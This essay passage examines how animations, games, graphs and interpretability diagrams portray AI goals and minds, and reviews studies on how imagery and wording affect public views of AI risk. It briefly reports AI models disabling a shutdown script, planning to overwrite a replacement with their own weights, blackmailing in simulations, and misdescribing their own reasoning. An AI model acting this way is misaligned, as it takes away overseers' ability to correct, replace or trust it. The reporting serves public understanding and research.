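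Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran the most direct test. They first repeated the A-or-B procedure on seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, and found the same orderliness. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices the researchers had held back. Then they had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. The prize was a sponsor's funding for something the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of three AI judges, who didn't know which prize was on offer, compared the pieces written for the two prizes.

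| What the prompts differed in | Prediction, or side counted | How often the judges chose that side |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred prize or a less preferred one | Preferred prize | 51.2% |
| A plea to make a real effort, or none | Plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | World-class | 61.2% |
| A harmful prize or no prize | Harmful prize | 40.5% |

The outcomes the models ranked highest didn't motivate them to write better. Over 8,400 comparisons, offering one as a prize made no detectable difference. The models could write better, because they did when the prompt stressed that the competition was important and that they had to perform well. A harmful prize made their work worse, so they weren't ignoring the prize altogether.

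This is strong evidence against treating a high utility as a craving. Some doubt remains, because the models may not have believed that any sponsor existed, and a motive might affect things other than the quality of an essay. Zhou and Ackerman note that earlier work found models' preferences did predict which charities they recommended and which requests they refused.

A meter also displays amounts, which are harder to get consistently than rankings. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models to estimate a person's preferences in numbers, such as how much that person would pay for an item. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should take $10 to compensate them for getting the second instead of the first. The models' estimates were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function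 could reproduce them faithfully. The estimates were about other people, so they don't tell us how consistent a model's own preferences are, but they are a reason not to trust a precise figure just because a language model supplied it.

A utility meter is a reasonable summary of how a current language model answers a long series of A-or-B questions, but a much less convincing picture of what drives the model while it works.

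### A device with a target and no mind

A goal meter would be exactly right for one kind of machine, though that machine can't exist. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky calls it the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. It can also make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. If it resets 99 per cent of the futures in which a coin lands heads and 1 per cent of those in which it lands tails, the odds change from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

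In the story, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. The Pump doesn't understand English, so you show it her photograph and set it to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The Pump has a Regret Button and automatically avoids futures in which the user presses it. As you reach for the button, a burning beam falls on you.

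The Pump, which Yudkowsky says is not sentient, has only discarded the futures in which somebody presses the button, and your death is one way to prevent that, though an audience could easily see malice in the beam. If you rule out explosions, your mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. You also want her healthy, unburned and not terrified, and would rather the dog survived, but her distance from the building doesn't reflect any of this. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

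The distance is a utility function that a person typed in and that the Pump acts on directly. The Pump isn't trained, so it has no reward and no learned goal that could differ from the target. The story therefore clearly illustrates a badly chosen target, but it doesn't help explain the failure in CoinRun, where the target was fine.

The meter also doesn't show how strongly the Pump favours greater distance. Suppose an ordinary rescue was 1,000 times likelier than a gas explosion before you switched the Pump on. The explosion becomes the likelier outcome only if your settings favour the extra distance by more than 1,000 to 1. With weaker settings and the same meter, a firefighter probably carries her out. The disaster in Yudkowsky's story depends on a very powerful optimizer as well as a bad target, and a video that showed only the distance climbing would leave out the optimizer's power.

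Rational Animations' *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023) adapted the essay, with small changes that Yudkowsky approved, to start a series on giving AI systems the right target. The video's summary goes from the Pump to the claim that humanity has no idea how to make AI systems follow complex goals that track human values, which the story doesn't establish by itself. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were citing the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the example isn't about an AI and that his point was how much information it takes to specify what people value. A system might understand all of that information and still aim at something else, but showing that it would requires a separate argument about training.

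### Thirty septendecillion paperclips

Universal Paperclips, a browser game that the designer Frank Lantz released in 2017, puts the player in charge of a counter. It is based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. The game opens with the words "Paperclips: 0" and a button for making one. Nearly everything after that is text and numbers. Two million people had played it by the time of an interview with Lantz quoted in *2017: Universal Paperclips*, an essay from a series on the history of text games.

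Schmalzer (2019), in *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, observes that the screen displays only what matters to the paperclip maximizer. People appear first as "Public Demand", a percentage that limits sales, and later as "Trust", which the system can exchange for more computing power. It can earn Trust by doing good, with 20 units for curing male baldness and 12 for world peace. Eventually it releases a fleet of hypnotic drones, after which Public Demand no longer matters and all of Earth's resources become available for paperclips. The game doesn't explain what happened to everybody, and Schmalzer points out that there is no reason for it to, since people are no longer part of the maximizer's calculations.

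A counter can show this kind of indifference better than a monster can, because a monster that destroys a city seems to hate it. Here, none of the numbers track the city. Near the end, the system takes itself apart for material, including its memory, and the player clicks the original button to make the last few clips by hand. The screen then shows about thirty septendecillion paperclips, a 3 followed by 55 zeros.

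But the game also makes the number appealing to people. Lantz wanted players to notice that they were intelligent people doggedly pursuing an arbitrary goal, only because "it's fun to make this number go up". A writer for Vice describes a friend who became choked up when the percentage of the universe explored, stuck at zero for a long time, finally began to climb. Unlike this player, who stared at his number for hours, the CoinRun agent may never have received its score. The game therefore teaches people how absorbing a number can be for a person, and those who have played it may assume that an AI system feels the same pull.

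The count doesn't show where the goal came from either. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in a reference guide to alignment, reports that Yudkowsky has since said the paperclip story was meant to be about an AI system that people gave some other goal, and whose training left it with one that looks completely arbitrary to them. Nobody in the laboratory would have thought of counting paperclips, so the counter on the screen shows something the developers couldn't see. Many people instead take the story to be about a system that somebody told to make paperclips, in which case the developers chose the number and could watch it rise.

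It is hard to show several aims with one count. A utility function can combine them, as a good one for the Outcome Pump would combine a mother's life, health and peace of mind, but the total doesn't show how it trades them off. The order of events can also mislead viewers. For a while, the maximizer in the game works to win trust, and it cures cancer along the way. A viewer who saw only that part, without the paperclip count on screen, would think it was trying to help people.

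Counters also make figures look more certain than they are. The game shows its final total down to the last digit, but most of those digits are meaningless zeros, because the programming language can store whole numbers exactly only up to about nine quadrillion. *2017: Universal Paperclips* adds that Lantz had to overwrite individual characters to make the last stretch of the count look right. This does no harm in a game, but in an explainer, a similar display of a real system's "goal" would hide that researchers had only inferred it.

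A change in an AI's goals is the hardest thing for a counter to show, and the game makes a clever attempt. In its last stage, the player sends out probes that copy themselves, and some of the copies stop caring about paperclips. At one point the screen shows 77.6 octillion descendants, of which 5.9 octillion, or roughly 1 in 13, have been "lost to value drift". This line appears between the probes lost to hazards and those lost in combat, which makes drift look like another way of being destroyed, even though the drifted probes still exist and soon attack.

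## Can a video explain an AI without giving it a face or body?

A video can explain an AI with graphs, diagrams or pictures of machinery instead of a character. These can show things that a robot can't, such as a trend over several years or the steps that lead to one word of an answer. But viewers can still easily imagine something behind a simple paperclip counter that wants paperclips, and narration and labels often suggest a mind even when the pictures don't.

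### A line that keeps rising

In 2025 Rational Animations and the campaign group ControlAI built a video around one graph of AI capability over time. The script starts in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could answer short factual questions. It moves on to GPT-3.5 in 2022 and the models of 2025, which could pass PhD-level exams. The narrator then extends the graph's line, which gets steeper once AI systems can design new ones without human help, reaches systems that outdo all of humanity combined, and ends at "incomprehensible machine gods".

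The graph shows that the warning is about a trend. A single robot on screen would look like one machine with a fixed level of ability, and viewers might judge the warning by a chatbot they had used recently. The narrator also returns to each stretch of the line to defend it separately, although one viewer found that the script went through the timeline about four times and could confuse newcomers.

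The graph's weak point is its vertical axis, because the script describes heights with examples of what models can do and never gives a unit. The examples put the models in order but, as with utilities, don't show how far apart they are. An artist could draw the same three generations of models on a straight line, a curve that bends upwards or one that flattens out. The shape of the extended line therefore comes from the narrator's argument, even though it looks like data.

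A graph with a unit is easier to check. In a TED talk, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025) cited a study which found that the length of the tasks AI systems could complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, the length grows about 380-fold in five years. On an ordinary axis, the curve gets steeper even though the doubling time never changes, so a viewer could easily think that AI systems had already begun to improve themselves. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step up is a doubling, the same numbers form a straight line, and only an upward bend would show that progress had sped up.

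The narrator's verbs may matter as well. Morris, Sheldon and colleagues studied stock market commentary that described a price as acting on purpose or as an object in motion. According to Columbia Business School's *When Talking Stocks, Mind Your Metaphors*, participants studied one day's prices, listened to an analyst and predicted the next day's trend. Those who heard the price described as an agent were the most likely to expect the trend to continue. If this carries over to AI, a line that the narrator says "climbs towards" superintelligence could seem more certain to get there than one that "has gone up so far". The experiment was about share prices over two days, though, so this is only a reason to test the wording.

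By the top of the ControlAI graph, the narrator is treating the line as a character. The machine gods "tower above us", and the narrator compares them to builders who find an anthill in the way of a skyscraper. The comparison is meant to rule out hatred, but it still implies that the system has priorities. Two readers of the script disagreed about the system's motives, which a line can't show. One objected that people wiped out other species through selfishness and short-sightedness, and saw no reason to expect the same of a very intelligent machine. The other replied that a lack of care would be enough.

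An image can also mislead without suggesting that the AI has a mind. When the narrator said that a large enough model should be able to do any intellectual task a human can, the video showed the universal approximation theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that a big enough neural network can approximate any of a wide range of mathematical functions as closely as you like. Readers pointed out that polynomials and enormous lookup tables have the same property. The theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that the network will work on new cases. This was the technical error that Writer later conceded. Most viewers can't check a formula, and showing one probably makes a claim look better supported than a cartoon robot would.

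### Drawing agency for a TED talk

Bengio's talk also used diagrams. Stefanie Posavec explains in *AI Diagrams* that the studio Odyssey Works asked her for "artistic, emotionally resonant diagrams" that would work on a large screen and later on YouTube. She began with rough sketches of the main ideas and their order, then developed a set of symbols with the studio. On stage, Bengio introduced a symbol for human capabilities, with a thread leading from it to represent human agency, "which gives human joy". Another symbol stood for AI capabilities.

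In Posavec's telling, babies learn words, language supports intelligence, intelligence gives people capability, and capability gives them the agency that brings joy. AI models also learn from language and gain capabilities. As people hand more of their tasks to AI, their own capability shrinks while AI's grows. Eventually an AI system could develop its own agency, decide that people are in the way, and deceive them.

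The diagrams show a relationship well. Half of the picture is about what people stand to lose, whereas a robot would draw attention to itself. Posavec thinks the diagrams affect a general audience more than dense academic text does, which is plausible, but she reports no test of it.

A diagram of agency can still suggest a mind, mainly because of the parallel with people. The audience has just learned that human agency leads to joy, so if the AI side gets the same kind of thread, viewers may assume that the AI feels joy too. In the survey by Gray and colleagues, people judged the capacity to act and the capacity to feel separately, but the human half of this diagram links them. "Agency" also has two meanings here, since Posavec connects it with choice and being human, while Bengio pairs it with planning. A system can plan a route to a result without having choice in the richer sense, so "planning"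 would be a duller but safer label.

The story also makes it look as if AI systems gain capability by taking it from people. Someone who relies on a calculator may get worse at arithmetic, but that doesn't improve the calculator. AI systems gain their abilities mostly from training, and they could improve even if nobody's skills declined. The story also has agency emerge once a system is intelligent enough, but developers also build it deliberately when they turn a model into an agent.

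### Dials, torn pages and things that grow

Other videos show the machinery. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) is the written version of a video by 3Blue1Brown, Grant Sanderson's channel of mathematical animations. It begins with a film script of a person talking to an AI assistant, with the assistant's reply torn off. A machine that predicts the next word of any text can fill in the reply one word at a time. This separates the model from the assistant as clearly as the shoggoth picture does, without using a monster.

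The lesson then compares training to tuning the dials on a huge machine. The dials start at random settings, so the machine produces gibberish. The training program feeds it all but the last word of a passage, compares its prediction with the real last word, and turns every dial slightly to make that word more likely. The scale of training is hard to draw, so Sanderson and Sun express it as time. At a billion additions and multiplications a second, training the largest models would take well over 100 million years.

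A chatbot gives a probability to every possible next word and sometimes picks a less likely one at random because the result reads more naturally, so it can answer the same question differently on a second try. A face on screen would make the second answer look like a change of mind, but a bar chart of the probabilities lets viewers see that the bars are the same and a different word was drawn.

Even this lesson sometimes uses language that suggests characters. Sanderson and Sun write that one operation gives lists of numbers "a chance to communicate with one another". The narration of *Large Language Models explained briefly* describes a "powerful magical machine", while the written text leaves out "magical". Neither phrase does much harm, because an explanation of the numbers follows.

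Sanderson and Sun admit that it is very hard to work out why a model makes a particular prediction. A long video by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, is about this problem. Its main goal, according to peterbarnett's *New video from Palisade Research* (2026), is to explain the idea that "AIs aren't programmed, they're grown". The video's maker, Petr Lebedev, also discussed the idea on the podcast Shirtloads of Science (2026). According to Summyt's automatic summary, *AI Is A Massive Problem. Here's Why*, the video follows the history of neural networks from early artificial neurons to next-word prediction.

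Describing an AI as "grown" corrects many people's assumption that a programmer wrote each thing a chatbot does. But it also brings back the image of a living body. An untrained network contains only random numbers, unlike a seed, which already contains much of the plan for the plant. Growing also sounds like something that happens by itself in the right soil, although developers choose the training text, what to reward and when to stop. "Tuned", from the image of the dials, makes it clearer that people shape the system but may suggest that they know what each dial does. A narrator could use both words and explain where each one is misleading.

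### A rhyme, step by step

Anthropic has published pictures of some of what happens inside its models. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) presents them to general readers, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical details. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the rhyming couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

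To picture the computation, the researchers first built a stand-in for parts of the model, with 30 million "features", patterns that often correspond to something a person can name. They named each feature by reading passages of text in which it was active. Then they drew a graph of which features influenced which others, removed the less important features and grouped similar ones by hand. The final diagram is therefore partly a result of human editing.

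In the rhyme graph, the word "it" at the end of the first line activates features for words with a similar sound. At the line break before the second line, these features activate others for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then promote features for making comparisons, which help produce "like" in the middle of the second line. The "rabbit" features also help produce "rabbit" at the end of that line.

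Because the graph describes a stand-in for Claude, the researchers also tested it on Claude itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added "green" features, it wrote a line ending in "green". The same change elsewhere in the line had no effect. In a random sample of 25 other poems, adding a new end word at the line break worked 70 per cent of the time.

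An animator could show all this with words, arrows and a switch. The labels determine how much of a mind viewers see in it.

| What the researchers found | A plain label | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break | Possible end words | Claude "began 'thinking'" of words that would rhyme |
| These features affect the words in the middle of the line | The end word shapes the line | It writes the line "with these plans in mind" |
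| Suppressing "rabbit" leads to a line ending in "habit" | A different end word | Claude can adapt "when the intended outcome changes" |

"Plans" is easier to defend than the other mental terms. The model's representation of a later word affects the words before it, and changing that representation changes both the later word and the words leading up to it. A viewer who hears "plans" will correctly expect this. "Thinking" doesn't tell the viewer what else to expect, and "intended" suggests that the model cares how the poem ends. The wording got stronger as the story spread. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* referred to "synthetic brains", and VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* used the phrase "hidden planning". The planning was hidden only because people hadn't had a way to observe it, not because Claude was concealing it.

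The clean picture also leaves out the failures, since a video that animates the rabbit example shows one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems.

Even so, pictures of machinery can show what a talking character would get wrong. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Inside the model, the researchers found one path that put the total at roughly 92 and another that worked out the last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. A cartoon robot explaining the sum at a blackboard would have shown the schoolbook method, because that is the method Claude described.

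### A machine full of words

A newer technique comes even closer to a thought bubble. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes finding the internal pattern for each word in Claude's vocabulary that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. The researchers can list the words whose patterns are active at a given moment. When Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared on the list, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

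This would make an excellent animation, because viewers could see the missing step and what happens when somebody changes it. But Anthropic describes Claude as having such a word "on its mind", and some of the words sound human. When the researchers told Claude not to think about something, the idea partly came up anyway, often together with "damn" and "failure". Anthropic suggests that Claude may be noticing its own lapse, but "damn" in a thought bubble would look like frustration.

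The method can only return single words from Claude's vocabulary, so its results will look like inner speech. The patterns also make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, so a screen full of floating words would leave out the rest. Anthropic says the experiments don't show that Claude feels anything.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of human consciousness inspired the work, call it a landmark but urge caution about parallels with the human mind. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced the core findings on another company's model. He expects the word lists to contain errors. He accepts that models have a kind of working memory but takes no strong position on whether it resembles the human version. His position would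 suit a narrator, who can show that "spider" affects the answer without deciding what, if anything, it is like to be Claude.

### Fires, parrots and a webcam made of flesh

Cheng and Murthy (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, widen the choice between a character and a machine for chatbot design. They sort designs by how human-like they are and, separately, by how much they make users aware of the labour, equipment and data behind the system. An ordinary chat window is human-like and reveals little. For the least human-like designs, they suggest showing a language model as a fire or a generator, to draw attention to its energy use, or as a data centre that analyses the user.

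At the other end, they exaggerate the human features until people become uncomfortable. Their example is Eyecam, a webcam in silicone flesh that moves and blinks like a living eye, making it hard to forget that a camera is watching. They also imagine a chatbot as an employee who claps loudly after everything the user types, which would make its automatic praise seem hollow. Unlike a cute robot, this character would keep reminding people that the comparison to a person is flawed.

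A video can also show an AI as an animal or an object. So and colleagues describe a physical parrot that sits on the user's shoulder, based on the criticism that language models imitate language without understanding it. Another of their examples is a boombox that uses AI to choose music to suit a person's dancing. They also designed short animations that play while a chatbot prepares its answer, each showing part of how the model works.

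Each of these images also implies something about the system. A fire shows that the system consumes energy but not that it can translate a letter, and it may frighten people because fires spread. A parrot suggests imitation, which is hard to reconcile with the "spider" experiment, and because real parrots want things, it may suggest that the system does too. So and colleagues present their ideas as a provocation and haven't yet tested them on users. A video could at least change images partway through, using a parrot for the imitation of style, a row of dials for training and a generator for the electricity bill, so that no single image has to represent the whole system.

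### When the mechanism hides the task

The main objection to faceless pictures is that they can make AI systems look too passive. A next-word machine seems like autocomplete on a phone, but AI agents now work through long tasks with little supervision. According to Summyt, Palisade's video describes language models that disabled a shutdown mechanism so they could keep solving maths problems. Bengio described a system that read that a new version would replace it, and then planned to overwrite the new version with its own code and weights. In both cases the model was producing one word after another, but even a perfect animation of any one of those words would not show viewers what the sequence led to.

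A blob that goes round a wall shows persistence much better, but an animator can also show it with a loop and no character. A user types a goal, the model writes a command, other software runs it, and the result goes back to the model as more text. If the loop runs fast enough, viewers can watch a list of maths problems get shorter. When a shutdown notice arrives, the model's next command disables the shutdown script.

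This shows what the system did and leaves the reason open. In Summyt's outline, Palisade's explanation is that training taught the models to overcome obstacles, and a request to stop was one more obstacle. Bengio calls the behaviour in his example "self-preservation", which sounds more like a wish to survive. Showing a frightened robot would suggest a wish to survive before the narrator had given any evidence for it.

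### The people outside the frame

The opposite objection is that when a robot character answers the question, viewers don't see the people who wrote its training text, the company that sells it or the electricity it uses. This complaint, which So and colleagues make about chat windows, applies just as well to cartoons. Sanderson and Sun's lesson does better because it mentions the workers who flag unhelpful answers and the special chips that make the training possible. According to Summyt's outline, Palisade's video includes companies that build huge data centres and restart nuclear power plants to run them.

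But a picture without a robot can still leave out these people, who could decide to do something differently. The line in the ControlAI video seems to rise by itself, and viewers learn only from the narration that companies are spending tens of billions of dollars and that people are deliberately handing more of the work to AI systems. Anthropic's diagram of the rabbit rhyme doesn't show a company either.

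An animator can show those people without giving the AI system a face. In the shutdown scene, the loop could run on a server while an engineer connects the tools, a manager sets the deadline and a user types the request. Viewers might then ask why anyone gave the system access to its own shutdown script.

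## Do pictures change how dangerous people think AI is?

Including an engineer or a manager in the picture may change whom viewers blame. Only experiments can show whether anything in the picture changes how dangerous viewers think AI is. The ideal experiment would play the same narration over several animations that differed only in how the AI system looked, then ask viewers how dangerous they think AI is. None of the experiments described here did that. Gray and Wegner varied what people saw in their video of the robot Kaspar, but they measured unease. Baake and colleagues varied the appearance of the presenter in their science videos, not of an AI system. The evidence on perceived danger comes mostly from still pictures and written descriptions.

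### The Terminator and the smart speaker

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) came closest to testing the effect of pictures, in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. In March 2020 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 US adults. Everyone read a short definition of AI, which mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves". One group then read a sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read a sentence saying that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither.

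The researchers also randomly assigned each person to one of four picture conditions. One group saw an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's assistant Siri. Another saw two real personal robots, human-like but not enough to be eerie. A third saw film villains: a Terminator robot, the logo of Skynet (the AI system behind the Terminators) and Ultron from the *Avengers* films. The last group saw no picture. The four texts and four picture conditions made 16 combinations.

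Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, paying for AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. Bingaman and colleagues reversed the scores for the ban question and averaged all three into an index of support from 0 to 4.

The pictures had no significant effect of their own (p = .25). If the pictures did nothing, differences at least this large would still appear about a quarter of the time. With roughly 500 people in each picture group, the survey had a good chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.16 points between two groups. A large overall effect of these pictures is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

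The text made slightly more difference. Average support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one. Neither group differed reliably from people who read no extra sentence, who averaged 2.50.

The effect of a picture also depended somewhat on the text beside it. This interaction was statistically significant but accounted for only about 1 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in support. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who knew little about AI couldn't tell what a picture of it was supposed to mean until a matching text told them. They cite mixed results from research on other subjects. One study found that pictures reinforced the effect of text on opinions about climate change, while another found no such interaction in people's emotional responses.

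### Where the half-point gap comes from

Of the 16 combinations in the paper, support for AI was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the smart speaker and Siri with the hopeful sentence. It was lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film villains with the frightening sentence. This gap of about half a point doesn't prove that scary pictures reduce support by that much, because the two groups also saw different sentences.

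But the two groups also read different sentences. Changing the sentence made an average difference of 0.18 points across all the pictures, so the words alone could account for a good part of the 0.48. Isolating the effect of the villains would require comparing people who read the frightening sentence and saw the villains with people who read the same sentence and saw no picture. Bingaman and colleagues plot all 16 averages but give exact figures only for the highest and lowest.

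Comparing the highest and lowest averages also exaggerates the gap, because each combination had only about 120 people and the averages of groups that small differ by chance. Even if neither words nor pictures had made any difference, the highest and lowest of the 16 averages would typically have been about 0.3 points apart.

Support for AI is also an imperfect measure of how dangerous people think it is, since someone who expects a catastrophe might want more public money for research to prevent it. The survey took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released. If unfamiliarity explains why the pictures had so little effect on their own, they might affect people who use chatbots every week differently.

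The researchers also checked whether the pictures' effect varied by gender, education, age, party and religious attendance, and found that it differed between men and women. This was one of many comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated before a studio acts on it.

### Does it matter if the narrator says "thinks"?

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it. The researchers analysed answers from 815 Americans with no background in computer science, 89 per cent of whom had used a chatbot. Each person read seven or eight pages of articles and answered questions about AI before and after reading. The researchers excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong.

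Four of the five groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. The researchers wrote two versions of each explanation, with the same facts but different wording. They wrote that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in one version and "the mechanisms behind them" in the other.

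The wording made little difference. The researchers compared 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether AI will replace doctors and teachers, and whether people may lose control of it. They used Bayes factors to compare how probable the results would be if the wording had an effect and if it had none. When they combined the articles about both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The combined results on loss of control were about seven times as probable if the wording had no effect, but the evidence on loss of control was inconclusive for language models alone.

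A fifth group of 97 people read warnings instead: extracts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Anthropic's account of models that resorted to blackmail in simulations. Their rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. So a single reading session can change opinions, and fixed opinions alone can't explain why wording had no effect.

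The researchers call the result on loss of control inconclusive for this fifth group, because its members agreed slightly less with the statements they judged after reading the warnings than with those they judged before. The earlier statements were mild, such as that AI systems can influence opinions, and the later ones were stronger, such as that people may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the second set was harder to agree with.

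| What people read | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| Language models, plain wording | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 3.18 | 2.49 |
| Warnings about AI | 3.21 | 3.07 |

All five groups started at nearly the same level, and the people who read the warnings ended up highest. The warnings probably made them more worried about losing control than a neutral article would have, but the researchers compared them only with their own earlier answers. The table also suggests that an article's subject mattered more than its verbs. People who read about language models agreed more with the second set of statements than people who read about film recommendations, whichever wording they saw.

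This is mildly reassuring for a narrator who says "the model thinks" now and then. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show human-like wording is harmless over years of videos. They also tested wording without pictures, and a sentence that has little effect on the page might have more when a robot on screen frowns as the narrator reads it.

### Precise machines and warm ones

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger ran two experiments in Germany that varied both an article's tone and its description of an AI system (*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, 2026). In the first, 862 people read a news story about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. One version stressed the benefits, and the other stressed harm, uncertainty and the problem of accountability. Within each version, the story described the chatbot as warm and empathetic,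 as precise and objective, or in neither way.

The table shows how much each version changed trust in the AI system on a seven-point scale, compared with the risk story that used neither description. The figures apply to people with average knowledge of AI, experience with it and attitudes towards it.

| | Neither description | Warm and empathetic | Precise and objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story about risks | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
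| Story about progress | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

The risk story with a plain description stands out from the other five versions, which differ little from one another. The gain from "warm and empathetic" in the risk story is also uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Silva Luna and colleagues had expected the descriptions to help most in the progress story. They suggest that readers of the risk story found the descriptions reassuring, whereas readers of the progress story already had reason to trust the system.

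This means a flattering description of an AI system could partly undo the warning in a studio's script. It is less clear whether the choice between a human-like and a machine-like system matters, because both descriptions were flattering. Nobody read about a cold, calculating machine or a moody, resentful one, which a red eye or a tentacled monster might suggest.

In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages, again in a hopeful or a worrying version, and then used a chatbot to learn about an unrelated subject. The worrying article made people more afraid, and that fear lowered their trust in the chatbot by about 0.05 points out of seven, though the article's overall effect on trust was too small to detect. Giving the chatbot a human name, a portrait and a warm style made people feel more personally connected to it but didn't reliably change how much they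 trusted it.

Neither experiment measured how dangerous people think AI is. People can trust a chatbot's medical answers and still worry about what AI will do to the world.

Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude from their online survey anyone who gave the same answer throughout more than one block of questions. That rule would have removed about three-quarters of the participants, so before analysing the data they relaxed it to exclude only people who did this in five or more blocks. If many participants answered without much thought, the survey may have understated real effects.

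### Thieves, gods and brains

People already have their own pictures of AI when they watch a video. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" (*From tools to thieves*, 2025). They collected 11,790 usable answers and sorted most of them into 20 groups. The most common comparisons were to a tool (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent) and a search engine (9 per cent). Another 8 per cent were to a robot, and some of these mentioned the Terminator. About 1 per cent compared AI to a god, and only 57 people compared it to a thief.

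None of the 20 groups was for monsters, although some included menacing images, such as a tame wolf that might turn dangerous and characters from folklore, including the devil. A shoggoth in a video is therefore probably a new metaphor to viewers, whereas a robot may resemble one they already have in mind.

People who called AI a thief trusted it less and were less willing to use it, while people who called it a god or a brain trusted it more. These are correlations, and the metaphors may not have caused the differences. For example, an illustrator who believes an AI company copied her work has a reason both to distrust AI and to call it a thief. Cheng and colleagues say their data can't show whether metaphors change behaviour.

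The relationship was also modest. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date of the survey and use of AI tools together explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 types of metaphor explained another 3 per cent, and adding scores for how human-like, warm and competent each answer made AI sound explained 6 per cent more. Warmth and competence predicted trust much better than human-likeness did, which makes sense because being human doesn't make someone trustworthy.

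There is better evidence that metaphors can change opinions about crime. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to favour rehabilitation after reading about crime as a virus infecting a city than after reading about it as a beast preying on the city. Similarly, viewers might want to cage or kill an AI system pictured as a monster, but inspect one pictured as a badly tuned machine. The survey of AI metaphors can't test this idea because it didn't assign metaphors to participants.

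The survey also suggests that results may date quickly. The share of answers that made AI sound human rose by 34 per cent over the period. People more often compared AI to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine. A cute robot that seemed fanciful to viewers in early 2023 may have looked closer to their idea of AI a year later.

### Is it worse if AI acts for itself or if it feels?

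A drawing can suggest that an AI system acts on its own, that it feels, or both. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) separated the two in four experiments with 2,702 Americans, using written descriptions of Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and summarises information.

All the descriptions included a cool breeze. The autonomous Corion switched itself on when the room cooled, and stopped doing maths to read about wind. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content for a long time. Other participants read that Corion couldn't switch itself on, or felt nothing. Everyone then read about a workday when Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

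The researchers asked how harmful AI in general might be, including to future generations, and whether people supported bans on advanced AI.

| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of feeling on perceived harm | Effect of feeling on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Raised it | Not varied | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | Raised it | Raised it |
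| 3 | 741 | Raised it | None found | Lowered it |
| 4 | 1,451 | Raised it | None found | None found |

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful every time the researchers varied it, but the effect was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation in the largest experiment. Feeling made AI seem more harmful only in the second experiment, where the description didn't mention whether Corion could act independently. People who read that it had feelings also rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that this assumed autonomy made it seem threatening. The effect of feeling on perceived harm disappeared in the later experiments, where the descriptions specified both qualities.

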